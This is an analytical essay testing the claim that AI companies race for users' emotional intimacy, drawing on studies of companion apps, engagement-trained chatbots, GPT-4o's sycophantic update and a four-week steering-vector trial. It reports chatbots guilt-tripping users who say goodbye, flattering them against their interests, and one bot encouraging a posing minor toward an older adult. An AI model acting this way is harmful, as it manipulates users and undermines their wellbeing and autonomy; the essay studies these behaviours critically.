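# The "race to intimacy": the claim that AI companies will compete for emotional closeness as social media competed for attention

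## What did Harris and Raskin claim?

In a March 2023 talk titled "The A.I. Dilemma", Tristan Harris and Aza Raskin predicted a "race to intimacy" among AI companies. They said that social media companies had competed for people's attention, and that AI companies would compete to make their chatbots the closest relationship in a person's life.

Harris and Raskin co-founded the Center for Humane Technology, a nonprofit in San Francisco. It started in 2018, initially to teach technology leaders and policymakers about the harms of social media, according to *The peril (and promise) of AI with Tristan Harris* (2024), an episode of the podcast How I Built This. Many people know the pair from *The Social Dilemma*, a 2020 documentary on the same subject. Neither opposes AI as such, and Raskin also works on a project that uses it to decode animal communication.

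Until 2023, Harris and Raskin focused on the attention economy, in which companies earn more the longer people look at their products, usually through advertising. They described the competition as a "race to the bottom of the brain stem". If one app holds people's attention with outrage or quick rewards, its rivals have to appeal to instincts at least as basic or lose their users. Nobody has to intend harm. In their account, a group of engineers set out to maximize engagement, which sounded innocuous, and addiction and polarization followed.

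A companion app is a chatbot sold as a friend, partner or character to talk to, such as Replika or Character.AI. A general-purpose assistant is a chatbot built for many tasks, such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, which some people also use for company. However, the Virginia Division of Legislative Services, in its *2026 AI Chatbots Report*, found no meaningful policy difference between an "AI companion" and an ordinary chatbot that someone uses as one. Preference training means adjusting a model to favour the replies that people rate more highly or choose over others. Harris compared its best-known form, reinforcement learning from human feedback, to clicker training for a dog.

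### The passage in the talk

Harris said on the podcast The Great Simplification that he and Raskin turned from social media to AI in January 2023, when people inside the AI labs called them (*TGS 214 Tristan Harris Transcript*, 2026). Within weeks, they presented a first version of the "race to intimacy" idea in *Synthetic Humanity* (2023), a podcast episode from the Center for Humane Technology. They warned that companies would "race to develop the best synthetic relationships" and called empathy the biggest backdoor to the human mind.

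They gave the talk to a private gathering in San Francisco on 9 March 2023, days before OpenAI released GPT-4, and the Center posted the video, *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), in April. According to a chapter list that a viewer left under the video, the passage on the race to intimacy runs from 44:51 to 46:03, a little over a minute in a talk of more than an hour.

Just before it, Raskin described a game modeled on AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that became stronger at Go than any human by playing against itself. Two AI players each get a secret topic, and each tries to make the other say positive things about that topic. The better persuader wins the round, both learn from the result, and they play again, millions of times. To do well, a player has to model the other's goals and work out how to influence it. Raskin called this AlphaPersuade and said it was possible with the technology of the day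 and would become better at persuasion than any known human, but pointed to no company that had built it. The analogy also has a gap. The rules of Go determine the winner no matter who is playing, but two language models might learn to persuade each other with tricks that don't work on people. Raskin did not explain how the skill would carry over.

Harris argued that a company whose business model is engagement serves up whatever gets a person's attention, and that applying the same model to large language models results in companies "competing to have an intimate spot in your life". Harris's example was Replika, whose chatbots people talk to as a best friend who is always there. Harris added that what Replika was doing was not illegal, and would not become illegal "under 19th century laws" so long as society allowed such technology to be pointed at people's brains.

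Raskin restated the point for emphasis. He said the engagement economy had produced a race to the bottom of the brain stem, and the next would be a race to intimacy, won by the chatbot that gets the "primary intimate relationship in your life". Companies would use AlphaPersuade in this race, along with "AlphaFlirt", which he did not define. He presumably meant the same self-play with seduction as the game.

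Harris then used the race to explain the industry's speed. Facebook took four and a half years to reach 100 million users and ChatGPT took two months, and Microsoft was already putting its chatbot into the Windows 11 taskbar. In his account, companies were hurrying because each wanted to be the first to form an intimate relationship with users. This explanation relies heavily on one motive, since a company that feared losing its share of the search market would have hurried too.

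Their other example was My AI, the chatbot that Snapchat had just built into its app using ChatGPT. It was pinned at the top of a child's friends list, and Harris pointed out that it would keep replying after the child's friends stopped at ten at night. When Raskin tested it by posing as a 13-year-old about to go on a romantic trip with a much older adult, the bot was encouraging throughout. That exchange is alarming, but it is evidence of missing safeguards rather than of a race. On the race itself, Harris offered only his interpretation of Snapchat's motive, which was that it added the chatbot because it would otherwise lose to companies that did. The source list under the video includes a news report on Snapchat's chatbot but nothing on Replika or on persuasion by self-play. In March 2023, Harris and Raskin were making a forecast by analogy with social media, which both had studied closely.

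### Five claims in one

That minute of speech holds at least five claims, and they can fail separately:

1. AI companies will compete for emotional closeness with their users.
2. They will design and train their chatbots for closeness, because closeness keeps users.
3. One product will win each user's main relationship.
4. The winners will use the closeness to persuade users and, by implication, against the users' own interests.
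5. Existing law will not prevent it.

The claim about design and training doesn't include a mechanism. Preference training comes up in the talk only as an unreliable way to make AI systems behave, and neither speaker connects it with intimacy. But if people give higher ratings to warm or flattering replies, training on those ratings will make a model warmer and more flattering, even if no one at the company decided that it should be. The claim therefore has a strong version, in which companies set out to build attachment, and a weaker one, in which attachment is a by-product that companies then have little reason to remove. Evidence that attachment arises as a by-product doesn't show that companies set out to build it.

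The claim of a single winner is the boldest of the five, and the analogy with social media is weakest here. People can divide their attention between YouTube and Instagram in the same evening, and both companies make money. A person can have only one "primary" relationship by definition, but it could be with a husband or a sister, alongside lesser relationships with three chatbots. Raskin did not say what "wins" would mean in that case.

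The idea that the persuasion would work against users' interests comes from the rest of the talk, not from the passage itself. Earlier, Raskin had imagined bots that spend six years building relationships with voters solely to move them in some direction, and had said that loneliness would become the largest national security threat. Closeness can also persuade people without harming them, as when a friend convinces someone to see a doctor, so the worry depends on who directs the persuasion and who pays for it.

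Harris's legal claim applied only to the law at the time and to a society that did nothing to change it. Legislatures have since passed laws on companion chatbots.

### From attention to attachment

The idea spread quickly. Two weeks after the talk, the historian Yuval Noah Harari joined Harris and Raskin in writing a New York Times essay, *You Can Have the Blue Pill or the Red Pill* (2023), which mentions AI that can form intimate relationships but not a race for them. Harari described the race in an essay he published alone that April, *AI has hacked the operating system of human civilization*, where he wrote that the battlefront "is shifting from attention to intimacy".

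Harris and Raskin start from a company that wants to keep its users, whereas Harari focuses on anyone who wants votes or sales, and he considers intimacy the most efficient weapon for getting them. The AI doesn't need feelings of its own for this to work, as long as it makes people feel attached. As evidence, Harari cites Blake Lemoine, the Google engineer who lost a well-paid job in 2022 after publicly claiming that the company's chatbot LaMDA was sentient. Harari asks what else a chatbot could lead people to do if it can lead someone to risk a job for its sake. It is a good question, but one case is weak evidence of how often this happens, and no one had designed LaMDA to win Lemoine over.

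By 2025 the Center for Humane Technology was treating the shift as already under way. Its executive director, Daniel Barcay, said on its podcast *Echo Chambers of One* that year that the race for attention now seemed to be a race "for our affection and even our intimacy". He also made the weaker version of the design claim, worrying less about bad actors than about models that learn, without anyone intending it, to become whoever the user wants them to be. One guest, Pattie Maes of MIT, feared "bubbles of one", in which one person and an agreeable chatbot come to share a view of the world that nobody else holds. But Maes also cited an OpenAI review of real ChatGPT conversations that fits poorly with the prediction. It found that only a very small percentage of people talked to the chatbot almost as a lover or closest friend.

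In January 2026 the Center for Humane Technology gave the idea a new name, the "attachment economy," a term for businesses that profit from users' emotional bonds with AI. Its newsletter *Welcome to the Attachment Economy* presented this as the successor to the attention economy and credited the analysis to Zak Stein, a researcher who founded a coalition to study psychological harm from AI.

Stein's addition is an account of why the second race would be worse than the first. Attachment, in psychology, is the system that bonds an infant to a caregiver, and the bonds people form early become a template for later ones. Attention is about where a person looks; attachment, for Stein, is about who the person is. In the Center's summary, *The Attachment Economy Is Here. We’re Not Ready*, a practical difference follows. Someone hooked on a feed can detox. Someone attached to a chatbot is closer to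 a person in a bad relationship, who has to be helped out of it slowly and will grieve afterwards. The harm to look for changes as well. Hours of use matter less than whether a person has begun to prefer machines to friends, partners or parents, which Stein calls a subclinical attachment disorder, one too mild for a diagnosis. (Calling the preference a disorder settles by definition something that ought to be an open question, namely whether everyone who has it is worse off.)

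Stein also hypothesizes a mechanism for the worst cases. When people talk to each other, they constantly model what the other person feels and check the model against face and voice. Stein attributes this to mirror neurons, brain cells that respond both when a person acts and when they watch someone else act. In Stein's view, a chatbot has no inner state to be right or wrong about, so long hours of modelling a mind that isn't there could disrupt this process and bring on psychosis-like states in people who have never had them. Stein has studied dozens of cases, with transcripts and interviews, according to the Center's page for the episode, *Attachment Hacking and the Rise of AI Psychosis* (2026). Cases that come to light because something went wrong cannot show how common the harm is or establish that mirror neurons are the cause. "AI psychosis" is also not a clinical diagnosis, as the National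 Academy of Medicine notes in *What is AI Psychosis?* Stein's distinction between attention and attachment does not depend on the neuroscience.

### The missing economics

The sociologist Mark Carrigan made one of the earliest criticisms, six weeks after the talk. In *Tristan Harris on the AI Dilemma*, Carrigan wrote that it was "rather impressive" that the pair could discuss a race dynamic without discussing the political economy of the technology sector, meaning who owns and finances the companies and what their investors expect. Carrigan called the talk a prime example of "tech humanism", critics' label for the belief that better design can fix an unhealthy business model. *Why Silicon Valley Can’t Fix Itself*, an essay on Pocket, names the Center as the movement's hub. Carrigan still thought the talk's focus on intimacy as a turning point was valuable.

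The criticism applies to the first step of the argument, Harris's assumption that the engagement business model would carry over to chatbots. Social media companies want engagement because they can show more advertisements to people who stay longer. ChatGPT carried no advertisements in March 2023, and Harris and Raskin gave no other reason in the talk why a longer or more tender conversation would earn its owner more.

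One explanation the Center for Humane Technology has since offered is that companies want data from users' conversations. *Your Companion Chatbot is Feeding on Your Data* describes a loop: an engaging companion draws out more conversation, the company trains its model on that conversation, the model becomes more engaging, and investors value the company more highly. The Center quotes the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, which saw "tremendous opportunity to generate market value" in apps like Character.AI for this reason, and says that OpenAI and Anthropic have similar incentives. Carlton, the Center's policy director, went further in *What Are AI Companion Chatbots?*, writing that AI platforms had moved away from the advertising model altogether.

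The other reason is advertising. Barcay (2025) wrote in *Advertising is Coming to AI. It's Going to Be a Disaster* that by November 2025 Google was testing advertisements in chatbot answers and OpenAI was hiring for an advertising platform. Barcay describes a "race for context", in which the winning product is the one that seems to understand its user best, and everything it knows in order to help the user is also what it would need to manipulate them. If a company rewards its model for sales, the model can learn to steer conversations in ways that no engineer designed. Advertisers are the paying customers that the claim about persuasion had lacked. Barcay's essay suggests that the two seemingly contradictory accounts fit together because technology platforms pursue growth first and turn to advertising when growth slows.

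This answers a good part of Carrigan's complaint. The later writing covers who profits and how, and Barcay asks for regulation as well as better design. It covers much less about ownership, or about why so many people were lonely enough to want the product. Academic work gives a fuller account of the political economy. In *Cruel companionship* (2025), for example, Muldoon and Parke argue that companion apps turn intimacy into a commodity by promising a reciprocal relationship that the product can never deliver. The Center also leaves out a cost of the data loop. Every reply uses computing power, so a company that charges a flat monthly fee can lose money on its most devoted users, unless their conversations or their loyalty are worth more than the computing they use.

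## Do AI companies compete for emotional closeness?

Companion apps are the easiest place to look for a race to intimacy, because they sell closeness. They earn money from subscriptions, advertising and in-app purchases. *Playing Games with My Heart* (Rauh, Blankvoort and colleagues, 2026) cites counts of 16 active apps in 2022, 86 in 2024 and 337 by July 2025. It also cites a TechCrunch report that the apps were on track to take in $120 million in 2025. That averages about $356,000 per app, so most of them presumably earn very little and have a strong incentive to compete for users.

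### How companion apps hold their users

Chai Research runs an app where people talk to chatbots that play friends, mentors or fictional characters. *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert and colleagues, 2023) describes how the company tried to make its chatbots more engaging. Paying people to rank replies was slow, and raters found it hard to judge which reply was more engaging, so the researchers used the behaviour of the app's own users instead. A reply counted as engaging if the user kept writing after it, and as a failure if the conversation stopped there. The team trained a second, smaller model to predict this outcome from the text. The chatbot then drafted four replies at a time, and the user saw only the one with the highest predicted engagement.

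The team checked the results with A/B tests, which give different versions of a product to randomly chosen groups of users. The method lengthened conversations by up to 70%. A 30-day test also measured retention, the share of new users who were still active at the end:

| What the second model predicted | Change in conversation length | Change in 30-day retention |
|---|---|---|
| The user will keep writing | +23.6% | +12.1% |
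| The user won't ask for a different reply | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

The replies that prolong a conversation are evidently somewhat different from those that bring users back the next month. The Chai tests are good evidence that a company trained its chatbot to keep people engaged and that the training worked. They are weaker evidence about emotional closeness, which they didn't measure. The chatbot had learned its style from novels, and plot may have kept people engaged as much as affection did.

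*Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) studied the moment when users say goodbye to a chatbot. Users said goodbye in 11% to 23% of conversations across three datasets, and in more than half of the longest ones. A goodbye gives the company advance warning that a user is about to leave, which it would not get if the user just closed the browser tab.

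For their audit, the researchers had GPT-4o play the user on six companion apps. After four exchanges it sent a farewell, 200 times per app, and two of the authors sorted the replies. They counted a reply as manipulative if, for example, it made the user feel guilty for leaving or dangled a reason to stay. The rate was 59% on PolyBuzz, 57% on Talkie, 31% on Replika, 26.5% on Character.AI and 13.5% on Chai. On Flourish, a wellness app that operates as a public benefit corporation, it was zero. (The study's headline average of 37% leaves Flourish out.)

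The audit recorded what the chatbots wrote, not why, so these figures don't establish that the behaviour was company policy, though De Freitas and colleagues lean towards that reading. The behaviour could also come from training data, because language models learn from human writing, in which people often protest when someone leaves. The characters themselves may be another cause. On PolyBuzz, Talkie and Character.AI the auditors picked popular characters at random, and Character.AI advertises that its users create the characters. A character written as a jealous lover will probably protest when the user says goodbye. Chai also fits the policy explanation poorly, because it had openly trained for engagement yet had the lowest rate of the five apps that produced any manipulative replies, although its system may have changed since 2023. The audit does establish that several companies left this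 behaviour in place when at least one competitor operated without it.

Fixed text in an app's menus is better evidence of a company's intent than chatbot replies, which a model generates. *The AI Genie Phenomenon and Three Types of AI Chatbot Addiction* (Shen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) quotes Character.AI's warning to people deleting their accounts that they would lose "the love that we shared".

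### What a clingy goodbye achieves

De Freitas and colleagues then tested whether such replies keep people chatting. In their main experiment, 1,161 adults chatted for 15 minutes with a companion called Jessie, built on GPT-4, and then had to say goodbye. Jessie answered with one of six scripted replies, five taken from the audit. Participants could then leave at once or continue for up to ten minutes.

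When the chatbot, Jessie, replied with a plain goodbye, people sent 0.23 more messages on average and stayed for 16 seconds. When it replied "before you go, I want to say one more thing", they sent 3.60 messages and stayed for 98 seconds. Questionnaire answers suggested that they stayed out of curiosity. With all five manipulative scripts, anger also led people to write more, often to tell the chatbot off. Enjoyment explained none of the effect. In three-quarters of 250 conversations that continued after a manipulative reply, the person said again that they were leaving.

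In a separate experiment, 1,137 people read a single goodbye exchange from an imaginary app and rated how likely they would be to stop using it. The table shows both results.

| Reply to the goodbye | Further messages | Intention to quit (out of 100) |
|---|---|---|
| Plain goodbye | 0.23 | 45.6 |
| "One more thing" | 3.60 | 43.0 |
| Grabs the user by the arm | 1.59 | 73.8 |
| Complains of getting no answer | 1.46 | 60.2 |
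| "You're leaving already?" | 0.98 | 47.9 |
| "I exist solely for you" | 0.93 | 70.0 |

Physical restraint, pleading and pressure to answer all raised the intention to quit. "One more thing" did not, and neither did "You're leaving already?"

This is a mixed result for Harris and Raskin. The reply that appeals most directly to a bond, "I exist solely for you", was the least effective at keeping people talking and put many of them off. The most effective reply was a cliffhanger. In a further experiment with 1,160 people, it worked as well after five minutes of conversation as after fifteen, so it hardly depends on closeness. But everyone in these experiments was new to the chatbot. Someone who has talked to the same Replika for two years may react very differently to "please don't leave".

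### Features that someone had to design

Rauh and colleagues, most of them at Trinity College Dublin, studied the apps through which people use the chatbots. In November 2025 they went through Replika, Linky, Paradot, HiWaifu and Nomi as new users, first without paying and then with a subscription. They recorded 276 instances of dark patterns, which are designs that steer users into choices that benefit the company at the users' expense. Many are also common in phone games, such as a huge "subscribe" button beside a tiny "X". All five apps had their own virtual currencies, which make it harder for users to see how much real money they have spent.

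Other features use the user's relationship with a character to encourage continued use or payment. Replika, Linky and Paradot give the relationship a level, and higher levels unlock features such as more "intimacy". Replika shows the companion's avatar behind the subscription screen. When the researchers told Nomi's chatbot that they were going to unsubscribe and delete the app, its reply included "Wait, please don't go!"

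The reply could be an accident of training, but someone had to design the levels, prices and currencies. This makes the Dublin audit the strongest evidence that some companies deliberately build attachment into their products. The total of 276 is less precise than it looks because it depends on the researchers' judgement. They disagreed most often about patterns that earlier research had not defined, such as whether a character's thanks after a purchase should count.

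In a smaller study, *Breaking Up is Hard to Do*, Chen and Hiniker (2026) interviewed 16 young adults who were or had been in a romantic relationship with a chatbot. Most of them also shared parts of their chat histories. One woman's AI boyfriend would get angry and block her. Winning him back used up her free daily messages, and then she had to pay for more. Her account can't show that anyone designed the chatbot to make money this way. The researchers found some participants through public posts about these relationships, so the group probably leans towards the most involved users.

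### How assistants become warmer

Most people who turn to AI for company use a general-purpose assistant rather than a companion app. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey of 2,028 adults chosen to match the UK population. A third had used AI for companionship, social interaction or emotional support in the past year; 8% did so weekly and 4% daily. Among those who had, 68% used general-purpose assistants such as ChatGPT, and only 5% used a product made for companionship. A race to intimacy that left out general-purpose assistants would therefore miss most of these users.

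Assistants can become warmer without anyone deciding that they should, because preference training rewards whatever people rate highly. This went too far at OpenAI in April 2025, when an update to GPT-4o, one of the models in ChatGPT, made it sycophantic. It flattered users and agreed with them at the expense of accuracy or their own interests, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days after completing its release.

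OpenAI explained the problem in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). ChatGPT's training combines several reward signals, which are scores that make some kinds of reply more likely and others less likely. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI believes that this and other changes weakened the main signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. Before the launch, a small group of users tried the new version and seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that something was slightly off, but none of the pre-launch tests tracked sycophancy, and OpenAI sided with the users. Its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, had blamed too much attention to short-term feedback.

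This is an example of the weaker version of the design claim. By OpenAI's account, which it had an obvious interest in making sound innocent, nobody set out to make people attached, but the ordinary way of checking whether users like a product still favoured the version that flattered them. OpenAI withdrew that version within days, which suggests it won't pursue attachment whatever the consequences.

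Kirk and colleagues have evidence that the drift went well beyond one company. They gave the same 100 prompts to 100 models released from 2023 to 2025, and had GPT-4.1 score the answers from 1 to 10 for relationship-seeking, meaning behaviour that invites a bond, such as claiming feelings, disclosing "personal" details or showing investment in the user. The scores rose by 0.95 points a year, with a margin of error of about a quarter of a point. The scorer was an AI model, which may have counted some general improvement in conversational style as warmth, but the trend is large for a ten-point scale. The same team's four-week trial found that the appeal of such behaviour fades, so companies that train on users' first impressions will overestimate how much of it people want.

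### The case against a race

A trend towards warmth does not by itself show that AI companies are competing for emotional closeness. Companionship may be a sideline that the leading companies did not plan and do not much need.

Surveys find more emotional use of AI than the OpenAI review that Pattie Maes cited, because they measure different things. Rauh and colleagues cite a global survey from June 2025 in which 70.5% of people had used AI for emotional support, about twice the share in the UK survey. The OpenAI review found very few people using ChatGPT that way. If someone asks ChatGPT for help with spreadsheets 99 times and with a divorce once, a survey will count that person as an emotional user, while a study of conversations will put emotional use at 1%. Neither result shows whether that person feels close to ChatGPT.

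The smaller numbers probably matter more for judging what companies compete over. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google also sell their models to businesses and programmers, who pay for finished work and gain little from a chatbot that acts emotionally attached to them. But small percentages can mislead about how many people are affected. If 4% of British adults turn to AI for company or support every day, that is about two million people.

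Users may also turn assistants into companions without any encouragement. *AI Companions* (Linthicum et al., 2026), a report published by Stanford's Tech Impact and Policy Center, calls companionship "a mode of use, not only a product category". The report grew out of a workshop that Stanford organized with Anthropic, which employs Linthicum and one co-author. An AI company has some interest in attributing companionship to users, though the report also concludes that any sufficiently capable chatbot can carry the same risks as a companion app.

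This explanation fits some of the evidence well. Six of Chen and Hiniker's 16 participants had their relationship with a general-purpose assistant, in three cases ChatGPT, which OpenAI doesn't sell as a partner. But the user didn't always initiate the romance. One participant, who used Claude and Gemini, said it began after the chatbot wrote an essay for her and added a thank-you to "my human partner". When she asked what it meant, it asked whether she would be willing. The explanation also doesn't easily fit the rise in scores across 100 models. Every model got the same prompts, so a change in what users ask for can't account for the rise. Users could have caused it only indirectly, through the ratings and other feedback that companies chose to train on.

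### What OpenAI did about attached users

A company that never sought emotional attachment still has to decide how to respond once it knows that people are attached to its AI, as OpenAI has had to do publicly.

OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in August 2025, then restored it for paying subscribers after strong protests. Some users had grown attached to it, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026). OpenAI removed the model from ChatGPT again on 13 February 2026, saying that only 0.1% of users still chose it on a given day (OpenAI, 2026). The company also said that people had preferred GPT-4o's warmth, and that their feedback had shaped GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, which let users adjust how warm and enthusiastic ChatGPT is. Some users began building their own copies of GPT-4o, as Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *Panicked about losing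 GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions*.

The retirement is evidence against a race to intimacy, since a company competing for closeness would be unlikely to remove the model its most attached users loved. Carrying the model's warmth over to its successors is evidence for one, though a warmth setting that users can turn down is milder than a clingy default. The 0.1% figure doesn't measure how many other users would have chosen the model, because OpenAI had restored it only for paying subscribers. Rauh and colleagues cite more than 800 million weekly ChatGPT users, so even 0.1% could be several hundred thousand people.

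In October 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced that ChatGPT would soon produce erotica for verified adults, a move consistent with the prediction (Nolan, *Sam Altman wants to ‘treat adults like adults’*, 2025). But in March 2026 the company shelved the plan indefinitely after objections from staff, advisers and investors (The Next Web, *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt*, 2026). OpenAI said it first wanted to research the effects of sexual chats and emotional attachment (Android Authority, *OpenAI is retreating from its NSFW chatbot plans*, 2026). The feature still had no launch date in September (Crítica, *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos*, 2026).

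Investors reportedly thought ChatGPT's adult mode was too risky, though in a race to intimacy they should have been pushing for it. heise online's *OpenAI also buries plans for ChatGPT adult mode* adds that the feature would have contributed little to OpenAI's business. However, a company could drop sexual content and still compete on emotional closeness.

Income from the advertising platform that Barcay described, however, would give OpenAI a reason to keep people talking that a flat subscription does not. The strength of that incentive depends on what advertisers want to buy, and a question about dishwashers is probably worth more to them than an expression of affection.

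### One chatbot or several?

There is little sign so far of a single product winning each user's main relationship. Three of Chen and Hiniker's 16 participants listed more than one chatbot. One had used Replika, Nomi and Kindroid, and liked Nomi for its realistic photos and Kindroid for its explicit ones, which seems closer to comparing products than to being devoted to one. Another had both a human boyfriend and a companion on Character.AI, and began calling the boyfriend her "boy best friend" because the chatbot's replies were so jealous. The study wasn't designed to settle whether one product wins out, and 16 people are far too few to do so.

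Not all companion apps aim for exclusivity. Replika allows only one companion per user, but HiWaifu suggests similar characters each time someone closes a chat, much as a video site lines up the next clip. De Freitas and colleagues note that companion apps lose many of their users in the long run. People who leave do give up their relationship levels, any unspent virtual currency and a chatbot that remembers what they told it.

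## What do emotionally close chatbots do to their users?

Harris and Raskin feared that companies would use emotional closeness to persuade people against their own interests. This could happen only if chatbots that invite a bond succeed in creating one, and if people who feel that bond are easier to persuade. Researchers have tested the first condition fairly well but the second hardly at all. They have also studied whether the attachment itself leaves people lonelier or unable to stop using the chatbot.

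### A trial of warmer and colder chatbots

The best evidence comes from the four-week trial by Kirk and colleagues, who needed to vary how strongly a chatbot sought a relationship while changing as little else as possible. Written instructions such as "be friendly" work poorly for this because users can override them. When the researchers simulated users who asked for a different personality halfway through a conversation, models that had only written instructions shifted by about four points on a ten-point scale.

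The team used a steering vector instead. A language model represents text as long lists of numbers, which it transforms layer by layer until it produces a reply. A steering vector is another list of numbers, which researchers add at a chosen layer to push the replies toward a particular style. If *h* is the model's internal state at that layer and *v* is the vector, the steered state is *h* + λ*v*, where λ controls the strength and direction of the push. The researchers found *v* by training on thousands of pairs of replies, one relationship-seeking and one distant, so that adding the vector made relationship-seeking replies more likely and subtracting it made distant ones more likely. They set λ at −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 or 1, with 0 leaving the model, Llama 3.1, unchanged.

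Turning up the knob made the model more sycophantic as well as warmer. Its score on sycophancy tests rose from 37% to 89% between −1.5 and 1.5, a slightly wider range than the trial used. Some of the effects below may therefore come from flattery.

In spring 2025, 2,028 UK adults signed up to talk to one of the five versions for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. About nine in ten finished. The researchers randomly assigned half to discuss emotional and personal matters and half to debate UK policy. They also gave half of the participants a chatbot that remembered earlier conversations, but this made little difference. Another 1,506 people had a single session and answered more questions a month later.

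On the first day, people found the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging, on a 100-point scale, than the versions steered away from relationships. By the twentieth session the difference had shrunk to 4 points, because people had tired a little of the relationship-seeking versions and had come to like the others more.

Attachment, by contrast, increased. Participants reported each week how sad they felt that the week's conversations were over. This sadness rose in every group, and faster among people with a relationship-seeking chatbot. Most of the increase came in the final week, when participants were about to lose access. The feeling that the chatbot understood them declined, also faster with relationship-seeking chatbots, although these still scored clearly higher on average.

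| Outcome (0–100 scale) | Relationship-seeking minus relationship-avoiding |
|---|---|
| How engaging the chatbot was, averaged over the month | +7.4 |
| How helpful it was | +0.2 (no reliable difference) |
| Feeling understood | +10.3 |
| Sadness when the week's conversations ended | +6.0 |
| Intention to seek AI companionship in future | +5.8 |
| Seeing the chatbot as a friend more than a tool | +14.5 |
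| Belief that AI really is conscious | +4.9 |

A single session with a relationship-seeking chatbot had no detectable effect on people's wish for AI companionship a month later, so changing that wish seems to take repeated sessions.

Because people may not report their feelings accurately, the trial ended by letting participants either leave at once or say goodbye to the chatbot before the researchers shut it down. Saying goodbye took time and earned them nothing extra. In the daily group, 44% did so. Their odds of saying goodbye were about twice those of the single-session group, but the researchers had not randomly assigned people to these two groups. A goodbye also isn't always a sign of affection. Many people said goodbye to the coldest version of the chatbot, and 16% of them felt worse about it afterwards.

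The moderately warm version (λ = 0.5) scored highest on engagement, attachment and the wish for future AI companionship, and people liked the warmer version (λ = 1) less. This limits how far a race to intimacy could go, since a company that made its chatbot too affectionate would put users off. But the median model released in 2025 behaved like the trial's model at about λ = 0.28, so companies still had room to increase attachment by making their chatbots warmer.

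Relationship-seeking by the chatbot had no measurable effect on users' emotional or social health after four weeks. The estimates were close to zero, and their margins of error make an average effect larger than a tenth of a standard deviation unlikely. People's mood was slightly better just after talking to a warm version than after a cold one, but this benefit faded. The topic of conversation mattered a little more. People who discussed their feelings ended the month in marginally worse emotional health than those who debated policy. Compared with the single-session group, people who discussed their feelings had stayed the same and those who debated policy had improved, so Kirk and colleagues suspect that discussing feelings failed to provide a benefit rather than causing direct harm.

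### One extra case in 23

Averages can hide a minority who do badly. To look for such a minority, the researchers fitted two trend lines for each participant, one for how much they enjoyed the chatbot and one for how sad they were at parting from it. They counted falling enjoyment with rising sadness as a sign of dependency, by analogy with addiction, in which people keep wanting something they no longer enjoy. 23% of participants showed this pattern.

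They then calculated the "number needed to harm", a measure from epidemiology of how many people must be exposed to something for one extra person to be affected:

number needed to harm = 1 ÷ (risk with exposure − risk without it)

The number needed to harm was 23 for relationship-seeking chatbots compared with relationship-avoiding ones, or roughly 4 extra people in every 100. The reported odds ratio of 1.28 implies that about 25% of people showed the pattern with a relationship-seeking chatbot and 21% with a relationship-avoiding one. The number needed to harm fell to 11, or about 9 extra people in 100, when the comparison was between people who discussed emotional matters with a relationship-seeking chatbot and people who debated policy with a relationship-avoiding one. Emotional conversation with a relationship-seeking chatbot is closer to how people use companion apps.

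"Harm" is a strong word for this pattern. About a fifth of people showed it even with a chatbot steered away from relationships. The main calculation also counts only the direction of each trend, not its steepness, so someone who became very slightly sadder and very slightly more bored falls into the same category as someone who is struggling to stop. I would treat the figure as an early warning about a minority, not as a rate of addiction.

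A company that trains its models on ratings of single conversations could correct for the fading appeal of warmth by collecting ratings after a month. But the product might not become healthier if the company also rewarded return visits. In the trial, people's desire for AI companionship grew while their enjoyment fell, so warmth could still look successful when measured by return visits. This evidence is indirect, because the trial measured intentions and paid people to come back.

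Ten minutes a day is also far less than the hours some people spend with a companion. The model was open-weight and much smaller than the leading ones. The participants came from the general population, whereas people who seek out a companion may be more vulnerable. The trial is therefore better evidence about moderate use by average adults than about heavy use by vulnerable ones.

### How Replika users grieved

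Replika removed erotic roleplay from its app in February 2023, a month before Harris used the app as an example in the talk. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (De Freitas, 2026) describes a study that compared users' Reddit posts before and after the change. The later posts contained more sadness, more language associated with poor mental health and more complaints that the companion's personality had gone completely. OpenAI's replacement of an older ChatGPT model with GPT-5 caused a similar but weaker reaction.

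The researchers also tried to separate grief from disappointment, since customers get upset whenever a company takes away a feature they like. They asked Replika users how they would feel about losing their companion, a pet, or a favourite app, brand, game character, voice assistant or car. Users expected to mourn the companion more than anything else except the pet, but it did not stand out for disappointment.

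In the same research, Replika users felt closer to their Replika than to anyone in their lives except a close family member, while ChatGPT users felt less close to ChatGPT than to any of the people they rated. So something like Raskin's "primary intimate relationship" exists among committed users of a companion app, but this is poor evidence that it is spreading to general-purpose assistants. People who post on Reddit about their Replika are unlikely to be typical even of Replika users, and people may be bad at predicting their own grief. Even so, it is hard to read the reaction as anything but distress at losing a real attachment. A company can therefore hurt its users badly with a software update, even if it isn't trying to persuade them of anything.

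Users' attachment may be less specific to one chatbot than it feels. In *How AI Companionship Develops* (2025), Hwang, Li and colleagues had 110 companion users talk to a generic chatbot once a week. By the third week, the users' view of it had moved close to their view of their own companion. But they still had that companion, so the result doesn't show that a replacement would console someone who had lost one.

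### Do companions relieve loneliness or cause it?

The most favourable evidence comes from experiments. De Freitas and three co-authors found that talking to an AI companion relieved loneliness about as much as talking to a human stranger, and more than watching YouTube or writing a journal. This seemed to be mainly because people felt heard. Because these were experiments, the result can't be explained by lonely people seeking out chatbots. Over a week, each day's use brought relief again, but the relief did not build up, which suggests that it is temporary.

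A human stranger may still do better over a longer period. De Freitas cites another experiment in which daily texting with a randomly chosen peer reduced loneliness more than daily texting with a chatbot. The human pairs had met briefly in person first, which may have given them an advantage.

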